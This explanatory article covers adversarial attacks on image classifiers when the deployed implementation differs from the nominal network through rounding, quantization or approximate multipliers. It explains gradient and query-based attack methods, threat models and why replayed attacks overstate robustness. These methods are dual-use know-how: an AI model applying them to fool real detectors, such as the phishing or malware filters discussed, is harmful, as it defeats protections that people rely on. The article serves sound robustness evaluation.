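# Adversarial robustness when the attacker does not know how the model is executed

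## Adversarial examples, and the difference between a model and its implementation

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. The textbook case is a photograph with a pattern added to its pixels, too faint for a person to notice, that makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Adversarial robustness is how reliably a system gives correct outputs on such inputs. Researchers usually estimate it by attacking the system and counting how often the attack works.

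That count can depend on whether the tester attacks the network as it is defined mathematically or as a computer runs it. Mathematically, a neural network is a function on real numbers with fixed weights. A computer evaluates an approximation of that function, because it rounds numbers and its software orders the operations for speed. Sometimes the implementation also removes parts of the network or uses arithmetic circuits that are deliberately inexact.

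### How researchers define and score an attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual definition. Given a natural input x with true label y, a distance measure D and a small perturbation budget ε, an input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model assigns x′ a label other than y. The reasoning is that such a small change does not alter the true class, so it should not alter the predicted class either.

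For images, D is commonly a norm of the difference between the two images. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The convention that the change must be small suits images better than other domains. For example, an attacker who wants to get malware past a detector can rewrite the program freely, as long as it still does its damage.

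Robustness itself has two common definitions, and Carlini and colleagues give both. The worst-case loss holds the budget fixed and measures how badly the model can do within it:

E over (x, y) of [ max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The minimum-distance definition instead fixes the outcome, a wrong prediction, and averages the smallest D(x, x′) that produces it over the test inputs. For most networks nobody can compute either quantity exactly, so testers run specific attack algorithms and report the results. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence that none does, because a better attack might have worked.

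The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the tester tried within a stated budget, so it is an upper limit on the true figure. If the tester attacks only inputs that the model classifies correctly, either score can be calculated from the other and the model's ordinary accuracy. For example, a classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy and a 75% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 20%. Some papers instead count x′ as adversarial whenever the model labels it differently from x, even if the label for x was wrong, so success rates from different papers are not always calculated over the same kind of inputs.

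The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer, a negative one means an error, and zero is a tie. *Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues, 2021) computes the same difference on the model's output probabilities and calls it confidence. Suppose numerical error makes the class scores from two ways of running a network differ by at most δ. Their margins then differ by at most 2δ, so the two can disagree about whether an input is correctly classified only where the margin is within 2δ of zero.

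Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction to move each pixel to make the prediction worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-size step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one, which makes it slower but considerably stronger. JSMA also uses gradients, but changes as few pixels as it can.

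Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are minimum-distance attacks. Carlini-Wagner solves an optimization problem that balances keeping the change small against causing a misclassification. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear around the current point and steps towards the nearest class boundary. Both tend to stop just past the boundary, so their adversarial examples usually have margins barely below zero. By the rule above, a small numerical difference is most likely to change the model's answer on these inputs.

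An attacker without gradients can still find adversarial examples by querying the model. Score-based attacks, roughly speaking, estimate the gradient from the class scores that the model returns over many queries. Decision-based attacks such as the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only the final label. They start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. All of these attacks need a function to differentiate or query, and the attacker may have the network as its designers specified it, the machine that runs it, or both.

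### Why the same weights give different outputs

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, as s · 2^e, with a fixed number of bits for the significand s and the exponent e. The processor rounds numbers that do not fit. The format determines how coarse the rounding is, and neural networks have moved steadily towards coarser formats.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Gap between 1 and the next number |
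|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision (binary64) | 11 | 52 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Single precision (binary32) | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Half precision (FP16) | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |

Because the processor rounds after every addition, the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a minimal example. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, evaluated from left to right, is 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and is rounded to 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives 1. The result can also depend on precision, as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

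A neural network mostly computes sums. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many processing units and then combines the partial results. The split depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out the multiplication. The vendor's library selects a kernel based on the shape of the matrices and the type of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the library may use different kernels on two generations of GPU.

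The hardware beneath the software also affects the results. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the units that do most matrix arithmetic, truncate intermediate results in ways that the company does not officially document and that vary between generations. A programmer who asks for single precision may get TF32, a tensor-core format that cuts each input to a 10-bit significand, unless they switch it off.

Cooper and colleagues measured the differences that remain between GPUs when all the arithmetic is nominally single precision. They ran seven matrix multiplications, with identical input bits, on three NVIDIA GPUs of different architectures, an A100, an L40S and an H100. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs. When two GPUs disagreed on a multiplication, 88% to 99% of the output elements differed, and the maximum difference was between 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's scale.

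The inference engine, the software that executes a trained model, also determines which requests are processed together in a batch, which routine computes attention (the step in which a language model weighs earlier parts of the text), and what is kept in a cache. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) roughly ranks such choices by how much they change a language model's outputs. Number format and quantization had the largest effect, followed by the attention routine, the GPU type, and then the batch size and the division of work among several GPUs. Major updates to the kernel libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, far more than the differences Cooper and colleagues saw in single precision. Users would not normally think of upgrading a library as changing the model.

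Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how such choices can go wrong in production. The company serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. In December 2024 its engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler had moved some operations to single precision, so two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token did not. A fix in August 2025 exposed a separate fault in an approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Both faults were in how the machines ran the models, so inspecting the weights would not have found them.

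Other departures from the specified network are deliberate. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that are popular with chip designers because they save energy. One of them, quantization, replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with a few discrete levels, often 8-bit integers with a shared scale factor. An 8-bit fixed-point multiplication takes 18.5 times less energy than a 32-bit floating-point one, and 8-bit networks can come very close to their full-precision accuracy. A designer can quantize a finished network, or simulate quantization during training so that the weights adapt to it. The most extreme form of quantization restricts every weight to +1 or −1.

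Pruning deletes connections, filters or whole channels before deployment. Some chips also skip computations while they run. One design uses a small amount of computation to estimate whether a sum will be negative and, if so, skips the full calculation, because the usual activation function would turn a negative sum into zero anyway. The estimate is sometimes wrong, and where the errors occur depends on the input. Approximate multipliers and adders are simplified circuits that return inexact products and sums for some or most operands.

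A pruned or quantized network can be called a different implementation of the same model or a different model, and the choice is partly a matter of convention. Weights rounded to 8 bits still define a function on real numbers, which a tester could take as the specification. For security, the important difference is between the original network, which an attacker downloads and attacks at full precision, and the version that the phone or server runs. For that purpose, the original is the model, and everything done to it afterwards is part of the implementation.

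### Two functions, f and r

Szász and colleagues use notation that distinguishes a model from its implementation. The nominal model is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the vector of real-valued weights. The deployed implementation is r(x; θ, E), where E is the execution environment, which covers number formats, hardware, software optimizations, the order of operations, and any randomness in these. They study ordinary floating-point execution, but because E covers hardware and number formats, the notation also suits an approximate multiplier or an 8-bit chip, though it suits pruning slightly less well.

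f accepts any vector of real numbers, whereas r accepts only those that E can represent, so the permitted perturbations for r are only the points in the original ball of radius ε that E can represent. An attacker who finds an adversarial example for f may have to round it before using it on r. Ties cause a smaller mismatch between f and r. An input with a slightly negative margin under f can have a margin of exactly zero under r, and a definition of robustness that accepts ties will then count it as correct.

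When the environment is not deterministic, r(x; θ, E) has no single value. Szász and colleagues therefore define it as the set of all output vectors that occur with nonzero probability. To use their numbers, suppose the network only computes the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in single precision with rounding to nearest, and E permits any order of addition. Adding 2²⁴ and 1 first gives 0, while starting with either other pair gives 1. So f = 1 and r = {0, 1}. A claim that the deployed network is robust at x must then hold for every permitted x′ near x and every element of r(x′; θ, E).

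That definition ignores how likely each element is. This is right for a guarantee, since an attacker who can repeat a query may wait for a rare bad output. The definition is less useful for an attack success rate, which depends on how often each output occurs.

Sources differ on how often the set has more than one element. Szász and colleagues describe deployments as inherently stochastic. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and returned identical bits every time. Cankaya likewise got bitwise identical results from language models after fixing the GPU type, the software stack, the number format, the batch size and the division of work among GPUs. The exceptions were certain kernels for integer-quantized weights, in which parallel threads add to a running total in whatever order they finish.

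The two positions are compatible once we account for batch size, which E leaves out. A customer of a hosted model does not control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are sending requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of the SGLang inference engine, treats varying batch size as the largest source of differing answers to a repeated prompt. If E included the batch size, r would usually have one value, but for someone who cannot see the batch size, r is a set of possible values.

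*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) distinguishes repeatability from agreement between machines. Two implementations can each return the same bits every time they run an input and still produce different results from each other.

### How large the differences are

*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreements to identify the hardware and software behind a model. It gives a simple example with two 100-by-100 matrices, A with every entry equal to 0.02 and B with every entry equal to 0.005. The trace of AᵀB is the sum of 10,000 products of 0.0001 each, which is exactly 1. In single precision, an A100 computes 0.99999994 and an H100 computes 0.99999905. The A100's value is the largest single-precision number below 1, and the H100's is fifteen representable numbers lower.

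On most inputs, an error of one part in a million does not change the answer. Their other example is a question that is hard for a language model, "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?" They ran it through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three serving stacks, each time with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token and so removes deliberate randomness.

| Engine | Attention routine | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
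|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 |

The probability of "Yes" ranges from 38% to 56%, and the answer changes with it. The example is limited because the first two rows differ in both the attention routine and the GPU, so the table cannot show which one caused the difference between them, and because the middle row is a tie to four decimal places.

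The jumps are large for an error in the seventh decimal, probably because of the number format. The ratio of two output probabilities determines the difference between the underlying scores, and here "Yes" minus "No" is −0.50, 0.00 and +0.25. Such round numbers suggest scores held in bfloat16, the format in which Wimbauer and colleagues ran the model. Its steps are 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 0.25 between 32 and 64. A discrepancy that starts in the last bits of a sum can push a later value across a rounding threshold, and may grow to one or more whole steps by the time it reaches the output. The general lesson about margins still holds, but with a larger δ than single precision would suggest. Cooper and colleagues, summarizing earlier work on language models in bfloat16, note that where two systems' outputs diverged, the two leading tokens were within a fraction of a percent of each other.

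All of these errors are by-products of making computation fast, but Guesmi and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, as a defence. The adders inside their multiplier ignore the carry bit that an exact adder uses. On 100 million random multiplications of numbers between −1 and 1, the multiplier returned a product too large in absolute value 96% of the time, and the error tended to grow with the operands. In a similar test, errors from bfloat16 multiplication were orders of magnitude smaller. Ordinary rounding makes f and r disagree on the few inputs near a class boundary, but a multiplier like this one can move the boundary itself, so r is better thought of as a second classifier with the same weights as f.

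An evaluation can therefore go wrong in two ways. A tester may work on f alone and assume the result holds for r. This happens when a robustness proof is based on real-valued arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues built networks for which such proofs fail on the deployed system. Or the tester may compute attacks on f, replay them on r, see many of them fail, and report that r is robust, although nobody has attacked r directly. To interpret a published figure, a reader needs to know which function the tester attacked, which function they tested the resulting inputs on, and which function the claim is about.

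## Attackers who know the implementation and attackers who do not

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say which experiment would refute a claim of robustness. For a network that runs in inexact arithmetic, the threat model must cover the execution environment E as well as the weights θ.

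Let B(x) be the set of inputs within the attacker's budget around x that the deployed system accepts. An unaware attacker knows the nominal model f, meaning its architecture and weights, but nothing about E. They compute an adversarial input x′ in B(x) using f alone and then send it to r. This is a replayed attack. An aware attacker knows θ and E, so they can evaluate r and choose x′ to fool it. In either case, the attack succeeds only if r gets x′ wrong.

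Awareness in this sense takes more than knowing that a chip is approximate. Someone who has read that a phone uses 8-bit weights can imitate the rounding, but without the scale factors and the kernels, their imitation only approximates r, though more closely than f does. Many real attackers would probably have this kind of partial knowledge.

### Knowledge and access

An attacker's knowledge of a system is independent of their access to it. The relevant knowledge includes the weights, the number format, the kernels, the type of processor, and the seed of any random number generator. Each item brings the attacker's own copy closer to r. Access ranges from none, through seeing the labels or scores that r returns, to physically possessing the hardware. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights may be unable to reach the camera that runs it, and a customer of a hosted service can collect scores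 without knowing any of the weights.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by academics and security staff from companies including Meta and Norton, recommend that researchers state the attacker's knowledge and access separately for every component of a system. Knowledge would be perfect, limited or zero, and access would specify what the attacker can read or write. In their example, an attacker who knows everything about a model but nothing about the preprocessing in front of it has only limited knowledge of the system. An attacker who knows the model but not the arithmetic used to run it also has only limited knowledge of the system.

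Most papers instead describe attackers as white-box, black-box or gray-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), defines these terms by what the attacker knows and lists query access separately, as one of six capabilities. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, and the definition includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows about any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might, for example, know the model and its parameters but not the training data.

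| Attacker | Knows | Access to r | Place on the NIST scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | f | Sends the finished input only | Gray-box |
| Unaware, but able to query | f | Labels or scores | Gray-box |
| Aware | f and E | Can run a copy of r | White-box |
| Outsider | Little or nothing | Labels or scores | Black-box |

These placements assume that "system" includes the execution environment. Vassilev and colleagues describe the attacker more narrowly in their section on white-box evasion, as someone who fully knows the model's architecture and parameters. By that description, the unaware attacker is also white-box, since they know every weight. A claim that a chip resists white-box attacks could therefore refer to either attacker.

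Such ambiguity is common. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. One defined white-box to include knowledge of the training data, another excluded it, and a third described a gray-box attacker that matched the second paper's white-box attacker.

The work on approximate multipliers is a milder case. Guesmi and colleagues define three attackers in their 2021 paper. One computes attacks on the exact classifier, another queries the approximate classifier and trains a substitute to attack, and the last knows everything, including the use of approximate computing. In their list of contributions, they report that the multiplier cuts attack success by an average of 87% on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, but they do not specify which attacker this refers to. The journal version, *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and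 colleagues, 2022), repeats the figure and attributes it to a "grey-box setting", a term it does not use for any of its three attackers. It presumably means the attacker who has the exact classifier.

### Why awareness never makes the best attack weaker

An aware attacker can always ignore what they know about E, compute x′ on f and replay it, so every attack available to an unaware attacker is also available to an aware one.

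To put this in terms of robust accuracy, let R be the share of test inputs x for which r correctly classifies every x′ in B(x). This is the robust accuracy of r against an optimal aware attacker. Let R_replay be the share for which r correctly classifies the particular x′ that the unaware attacker computed on f. That x′ belongs to B(x), so every test input that counts towards R also counts towards R_replay. Hence

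R ≤ R_replay

The proof holds however good the unaware attacker is and however f and r differ. If r gives varying answers, the same argument applies to the probability of a wrong one. But the inequality does not give the size of the gap. If a chip still classifies 70% of the test images correctly after a replayed attack, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

Actual attacks are not optimal, so a tester can find that an attack computed on r works less often than a replayed one. This can happen when gradients through approximate arithmetic are useless. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to treat such a result as a sign that the attack is faulty, since an attacker with full knowledge can do anything a less informed one can. They also recommend scoring each input by the most successful attack tried on it. If those attacks include the replayed one, the measured figure for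 the aware attacker cannot be higher than the replayed figure.

No such ordering exists between the robust accuracies of f and r. Suppose the input is a single number, and f labels it positive above 0. Hardware errors shift the boundary, so r labels it positive only above 0.1. The attacker may change the input by up to 0.5.

- For a positive example at 0.55, the attacker can bring the input down to 0.05. f still labels it positive, but r does not, so f is robust here and r is not.
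- For a negative example at −0.45, the attacker can bring the input up to 0.05. f now labels it positive, but r still labels it negative, so r is robust here and f is not.

Both functions classify both examples correctly when there is no attack. On a test set of examples like the first, f would have a robust accuracy of 100% and r would have 0%, and on a test set of examples like the second, these figures would be swapped. A limit on the numerical error throughout B(x) would relate the two robust accuracies, but attacking f does not establish such a limit.

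| Attack computed on | Resulting input tested on | What the robust accuracy figure says about r |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | Nothing by itself; the true figure may be higher or lower |
| f | r | An upper limit, possibly a very loose one |
| r | r | An upper limit, which gets tighter as the attack improves |

The two ways of overstating security therefore need different remedies. A tester who measures f and attributes the result to r has never run r, so the figure may be too high or too low. A stronger attack on f cannot show which, and neither can even a rigorous proof about f. The tester needs either a proof that accounts for rounding or an experiment on the deployed system.

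A tester who replays attacks has run r but has not tried to break it. In this case the error can only make the system look more robust than it is, and the tester can reduce it by searching for inputs that fool r. Running more replayed inputs through the hardware is not enough if they all come from the same attack on f.

One study can contain both mistakes. A tester might attack the exact network, replay the resulting inputs on a software simulation of a chip, and then make a claim about the chip. The simulation computes a different function from both the network and the chip, so its result is an upper limit only for the simulation.

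### Whether secrecy makes replayed attacks sufficient

A designer who considers only replayed attacks is assuming that the attacker does not know the implementation, cannot query the system, and pushes inputs no further than f requires. The designer is also assuming that the implementation will stay secret for as long as the product is in use.

Whether an attacker is likely to lack this knowledge depends on the product. If a system's source code is public, the attacker can read its number format and kernels. Someone who buys a phone or a camera owns a copy of r and may be able to run it as often as they like. Apruzzese and colleagues also mention researchers who gained information from a device's electromagnetic emissions, which requires being near the hardware. A hosted service reveals less, although Wimbauer and colleagues have shown that its outputs can be used to identify the hardware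 and software behind it.

Even an attacker who never learns the implementation can optimise against it if they can query it. In a score-based attack, they send r an input x and a slightly altered input x + hu, where u is a random direction and h is a small step. From the two answers they calculate

[L(r(x + hu), y) − L(r(x), y)] / h

This is approximately the slope of the loss in the direction u. Repeating the calculation for many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. Every number in the estimate comes from r, so it reflects any rounding, pruning or faulty multiplication inside r. The attacker does not need to know that the multiplier is approximate. Attacks that use only labels also reflect these effects, because they trace the class boundary of r rather than that of f.

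The need to make queries does limit attackers. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries were not unusual. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The figures cover different attacks, so they don't measure progress cleanly, but a limit of a few thousand queries per user is weaker protection than it once seemed. An attacker may also be unable to query at all. For example, a network monitor may act on what it detects hours later, with no visible response to whoever sent the traffic.

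An attacker who neither knows the implementation nor can query it can still make a replayed attack stronger. A real attacker has no reason to stop just past the boundary of f, as DeepFool does, if the budget allows more. For testing transferred attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend inputs that the undefended network misclassifies with high confidence, because these are more likely to fool the defended one. They also suggest computing attacks against several source models at once. An unaware attacker could similarly run the weights in several common formats and look for inputs that fool all of them. Failed replays of barely misclassified inputs are therefore weak evidence of robustness, even against unaware attackers.

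### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Modern cryptographers follow him by publishing their algorithms and keeping only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, and say that testers should assume the attacker knows everything about how a defence works. Testing against such an attacker also covers attackers who know less, but not vice versa. They call withstanding an attacker who does not know about the defence an "absolute bare-minimum", and say there is no justification for studying that threat model. Carlini and Wagner used it in 2017 to show that some defences failed even against so weak an attacker, but have since asked others not to cite their paper in support of it.

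The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness redrawn for each query can qualify, provided the attacker is assumed to know its distribution.

An approximate multiplier is a poor secret because replacing it means making a new chip, and one leak affects every unit of the product, since they all contain the same circuit. Server software is easier to change, but an operator chooses among far fewer combinations of engines, formats and processors than there are possible cryptographic keys.

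Carlini and colleagues illustrate extraction with a defence that adds one fixed random vector to a network's outputs. An attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Someone who has the weights and can see scores can do the same subtraction here, r(x) − f(x). An approximate circuit's error varies with the input, so one subtraction will not reveal the design, but each additional query rules out some candidate designs.

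An implementation counts as a defence only when someone relies on it for protection. A company that quantizes a network to save battery has made no security claim about 8-bit arithmetic, and its testers may have attacked the full-precision network because that was convenient. But if someone cites the failure of those attacks on the quantized network as evidence of robustness, they are treating the arithmetic as a defence, and it should meet the usual standard of holding up against attackers who know about it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) similarly cautions that defences which work only in black-box settings may depend on obscurity.

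### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on powerful attackers. They see security as a matter of economics. Because no system is foolproof, they consider a defence worth having if it makes an attack cost more than the attacker gains from it, and they think companies are right to deal with common threats first.

Their best evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. They found blurred logos (23 pages), cropping (20), altered styling of the company name (25) and similar tricks, some of which phishers have used for decades. They found no sign that the attackers had calculated gradients, although the researchers say they cannot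 be certain.

The sample is limited because it contains only pages about which the detector was unsure. An optimised attack that worked well would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been included. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in the slides for their 2023 conference talk, in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

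Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and concluded that the attacks researchers study do apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than is realistic. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicly documented cases and notes that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, so it is unclear who would do so in earnest. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers can neither access the gradients nor query the detector, and that blind changes to traffic are the most practical attack.

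Querying can also be difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as four layers that check, in order, for automation, illegitimate access, suspicious activity and prohibited content. The first layer blocks rapid repeated queries. A blocked attacker usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and may get different responses to the same post. Estimating a gradient under those conditions would be very hard.

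However, these realistic attackers are not much like the unaware attacker, who has every weight of f, computes gradients on it, and never tests anything on the deployed system. The phishers had no weights, as far as anyone knows, and changed their pages in ways that happened to work. Evidence that attackers know little supports testing r against simple manipulations and small numbers of queries, but does not support testing it with inputs optimised on f.

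In a phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten web pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned only a probability of phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team had planned to build a replica of the detectors, but that takes many queries and the ranking favoured teams that used fewer, so they relied on their knowledge of HTML instead. They needed two people and 42 days, while the team that used 608 queries was one person who finished in 12 days. Query counts are therefore a poor measure of effort. None of the contestants could see inside the detectors, but the successful teams still searched for inputs that fooled the deployed systems.

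An attacker without gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows the same search procedure as a gradient-based attack, but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. This is less efficient, but an attacker who can test the candidates on r does not need to know the arithmetic.

The better argument for a secret implementation is that it makes more work for attackers. If an attack computed once on a public model no longer works on a million devices, some attackers will go elsewhere. How much this helps depends on how much work it adds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that robustness has not increased if producing an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a similar remark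 by Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He says that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable signature, not the optimisation. If so, a chip that makes only the optimisation harder adds little to their costs.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and object mainly to treating that as the only case worth studying. They defend work on limited-knowledge attackers against the charge that it violates Kerckhoffs's principle, arguing that such attackers are the more likely threat. Carlini and colleagues say that a study's purpose determines its method. A paper on stopping outsiders from fooling a particular spam filter needs a different evaluation from one on the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving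 car.

### When to report an unaware-attacker figure

The success rate of replayed attacks can be misread only when it is low. If inputs computed on f fool r for 80% of the test set, the robust accuracy of r is at most 20%, and establishing this requires no further knowledge of the hardware.

A tester can legitimately report a low rate as a measure of how well attacks transfer from f to r. "Of the inputs that PGD computed to fool the full-precision network, the 8-bit version misclassified 30%" is a sound and useful statement, but it does not imply that the 8-bit version is 70% robust. Comparing a replayed figure with one for an aware attacker is also useful, because the difference estimates how much the attacker gains by learning the implementation. Apruzzese and colleagues praise a study of this kind on FlowLens, a traffic-analysis system. The system's designers began with attackers unaware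 that it existed, then gave them more knowledge and capability step by step.

Occasionally the unaware attacker is the main threat. Suppose a manufacturer runs a public image classifier on a proprietary chip inside a sealed sensor, and the sensor gives no response that outsiders can observe. An attacker may have to compute an attack on the public weights without testing it on the sensor. The manufacturer can reasonably report replayed results as an estimate of present risk, if they include high-confidence attacks and the report explains why nobody can query the sensor or obtain one. That estimate holds only until somebody buys a sensor secondhand or the manufacturer publishes the chip's number format.

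## Why attacks computed with exact arithmetic often fail on an approximate model

Many attacks stop as soon as f gives a wrong answer. The numerical error in r may then be enough to restore the correct answer, so the attack fails when replayed on r, even though r is no harder to fool than f. The attacker only has to push the input a little further, and a linear model shows how much.

### A linear model with a small error

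Let f(x) = w · x + b, where a positive score means the correct class, so the score is also the margin. Suppose the implementation is never off by more than d, so |r(x) − f(x)| ≤ d for every input. If the attacker finds a point x′ where f(x′) = −k, then

r(x′) ≤ −k + d

and r gets x′ wrong whenever k is greater than d. The attacker needs to know roughly how large the error can be, but nothing else about it.

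Moving in the direction opposite to w lowers a linear score by a given amount with the smallest L2 change. A move of length s lowers the score by s · ||w||, so an input with margin m is m/||w|| from the boundary, and reaching a score of −k requires moving a further k/||w||. The same formulas hold for changes measured in the L∞ norm if ||w|| is the sum of the absolute weights.

With a margin of 2, ||w|| = 1 and d = 0.1, a perturbation of 2.0 in the best direction only reaches the boundary, where r could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. A perturbation in that direction is certain to fool r if it is above 2.1, about 5% larger, and no perturbation below 1.9 can fool r. The inexact arithmetic therefore changes the distance to the nearest adversarial example by at most 5% either way, and it affects whether r is robust only for budgets between 1.9 and 2.1.

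A replay test can give a very different impression. Suppose the attack stops at 2.01, where f = −0.01, so it always fools f. If the errors in r are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the attack fools r only 55% of the time. The tester will then report that the arithmetic blocked 45% of attacks, or 100% if the error always favours the correct class by more than 0.01.

With more than two classes, the margin replaces the score, and d is twice the largest error in any one class score.

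### What changes in a deep network

This description is reasonably accurate for ordinary rounding in a small classifier. Deliberate approximation complicates it because its errors are large, biased and dependent on the input.

Errors pass from layer to layer, so a bound that holds for every input can be far larger than the typical error and may exceed the margin. The inequality then still holds but gives the attacker no useful guarantee. Finding how far past the boundary of f an input must go before r also fails requires measurement.

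In a network with no bias terms and the usual activation function, which turns negative sums into zero, only the uneven part of the multiplier's error moves the decision boundary. A uniform bias, such as overstating every product by 10%, would increase all the class scores by the same factor and change no labels.

Perturbing an input further to lower the margin of f helps against r only if it also lowers the margin of r. Let θ be the angle between the gradients of the two margins at some point. A short L2 step against the gradient of f lowers the margin of r by cos θ times as much as a step of the same length against r's own gradient. At a cosine of 0.9, the step is 90% as effective on r as the direct one. At a cosine near zero, making f more confident in the wrong class barely changes the margin of r. A replayed attack can therefore fail because it stopped too early or because it went in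 the wrong direction, and a larger perturbation fixes the first problem but not necessarily the second.

### The approximate multiplier

The idea of using inexact hardware as a defence comes from a 2021 paper by Guesmi and colleagues. Their multiplier is built from a simplified adder called AMA5. An exact full adder takes two bits, A and B, and an incoming carry C, and outputs A + B + C as a two-bit number. AMA5 outputs A as the carry and B as the sum bit, so its result is 2A + B. Its error is A − C, so it is wrong for four of the eight possible inputs. The multiplier uses AMA5 only for significands and keeps the exponents exact, because errors in exponents can greatly reduce a network's accuracy.

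In simulation, the approximate multiplier replaced the exact one in the convolutional layers of two image classifiers, LeNet-5 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and AlexNet on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Neither network was retrained. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 97.93% to 97.67% on MNIST and from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10, while the multiplier used about half the energy of an exact one.

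They then computed eight kinds of attack on the exact networks and replayed them on the approximate ones. Every attack succeeded on 100% of inputs against the exact networks. The table gives the success rates against the approximate networks, including results from the paper's appendix for LeNet-5 with HEAP, a milder multiplier. The local search attack uses class scores rather than gradients.

| Attack | LeNet-5, AMA5 | AlexNet, AMA5 | LeNet-5, HEAP |
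|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 38% | 16% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 30% |
| JSMA | 9% | 32% | 42% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1% | 17% | 6% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 35% | 18% |
| Local search | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Boundary Attack | 17% | 37% | 22% |
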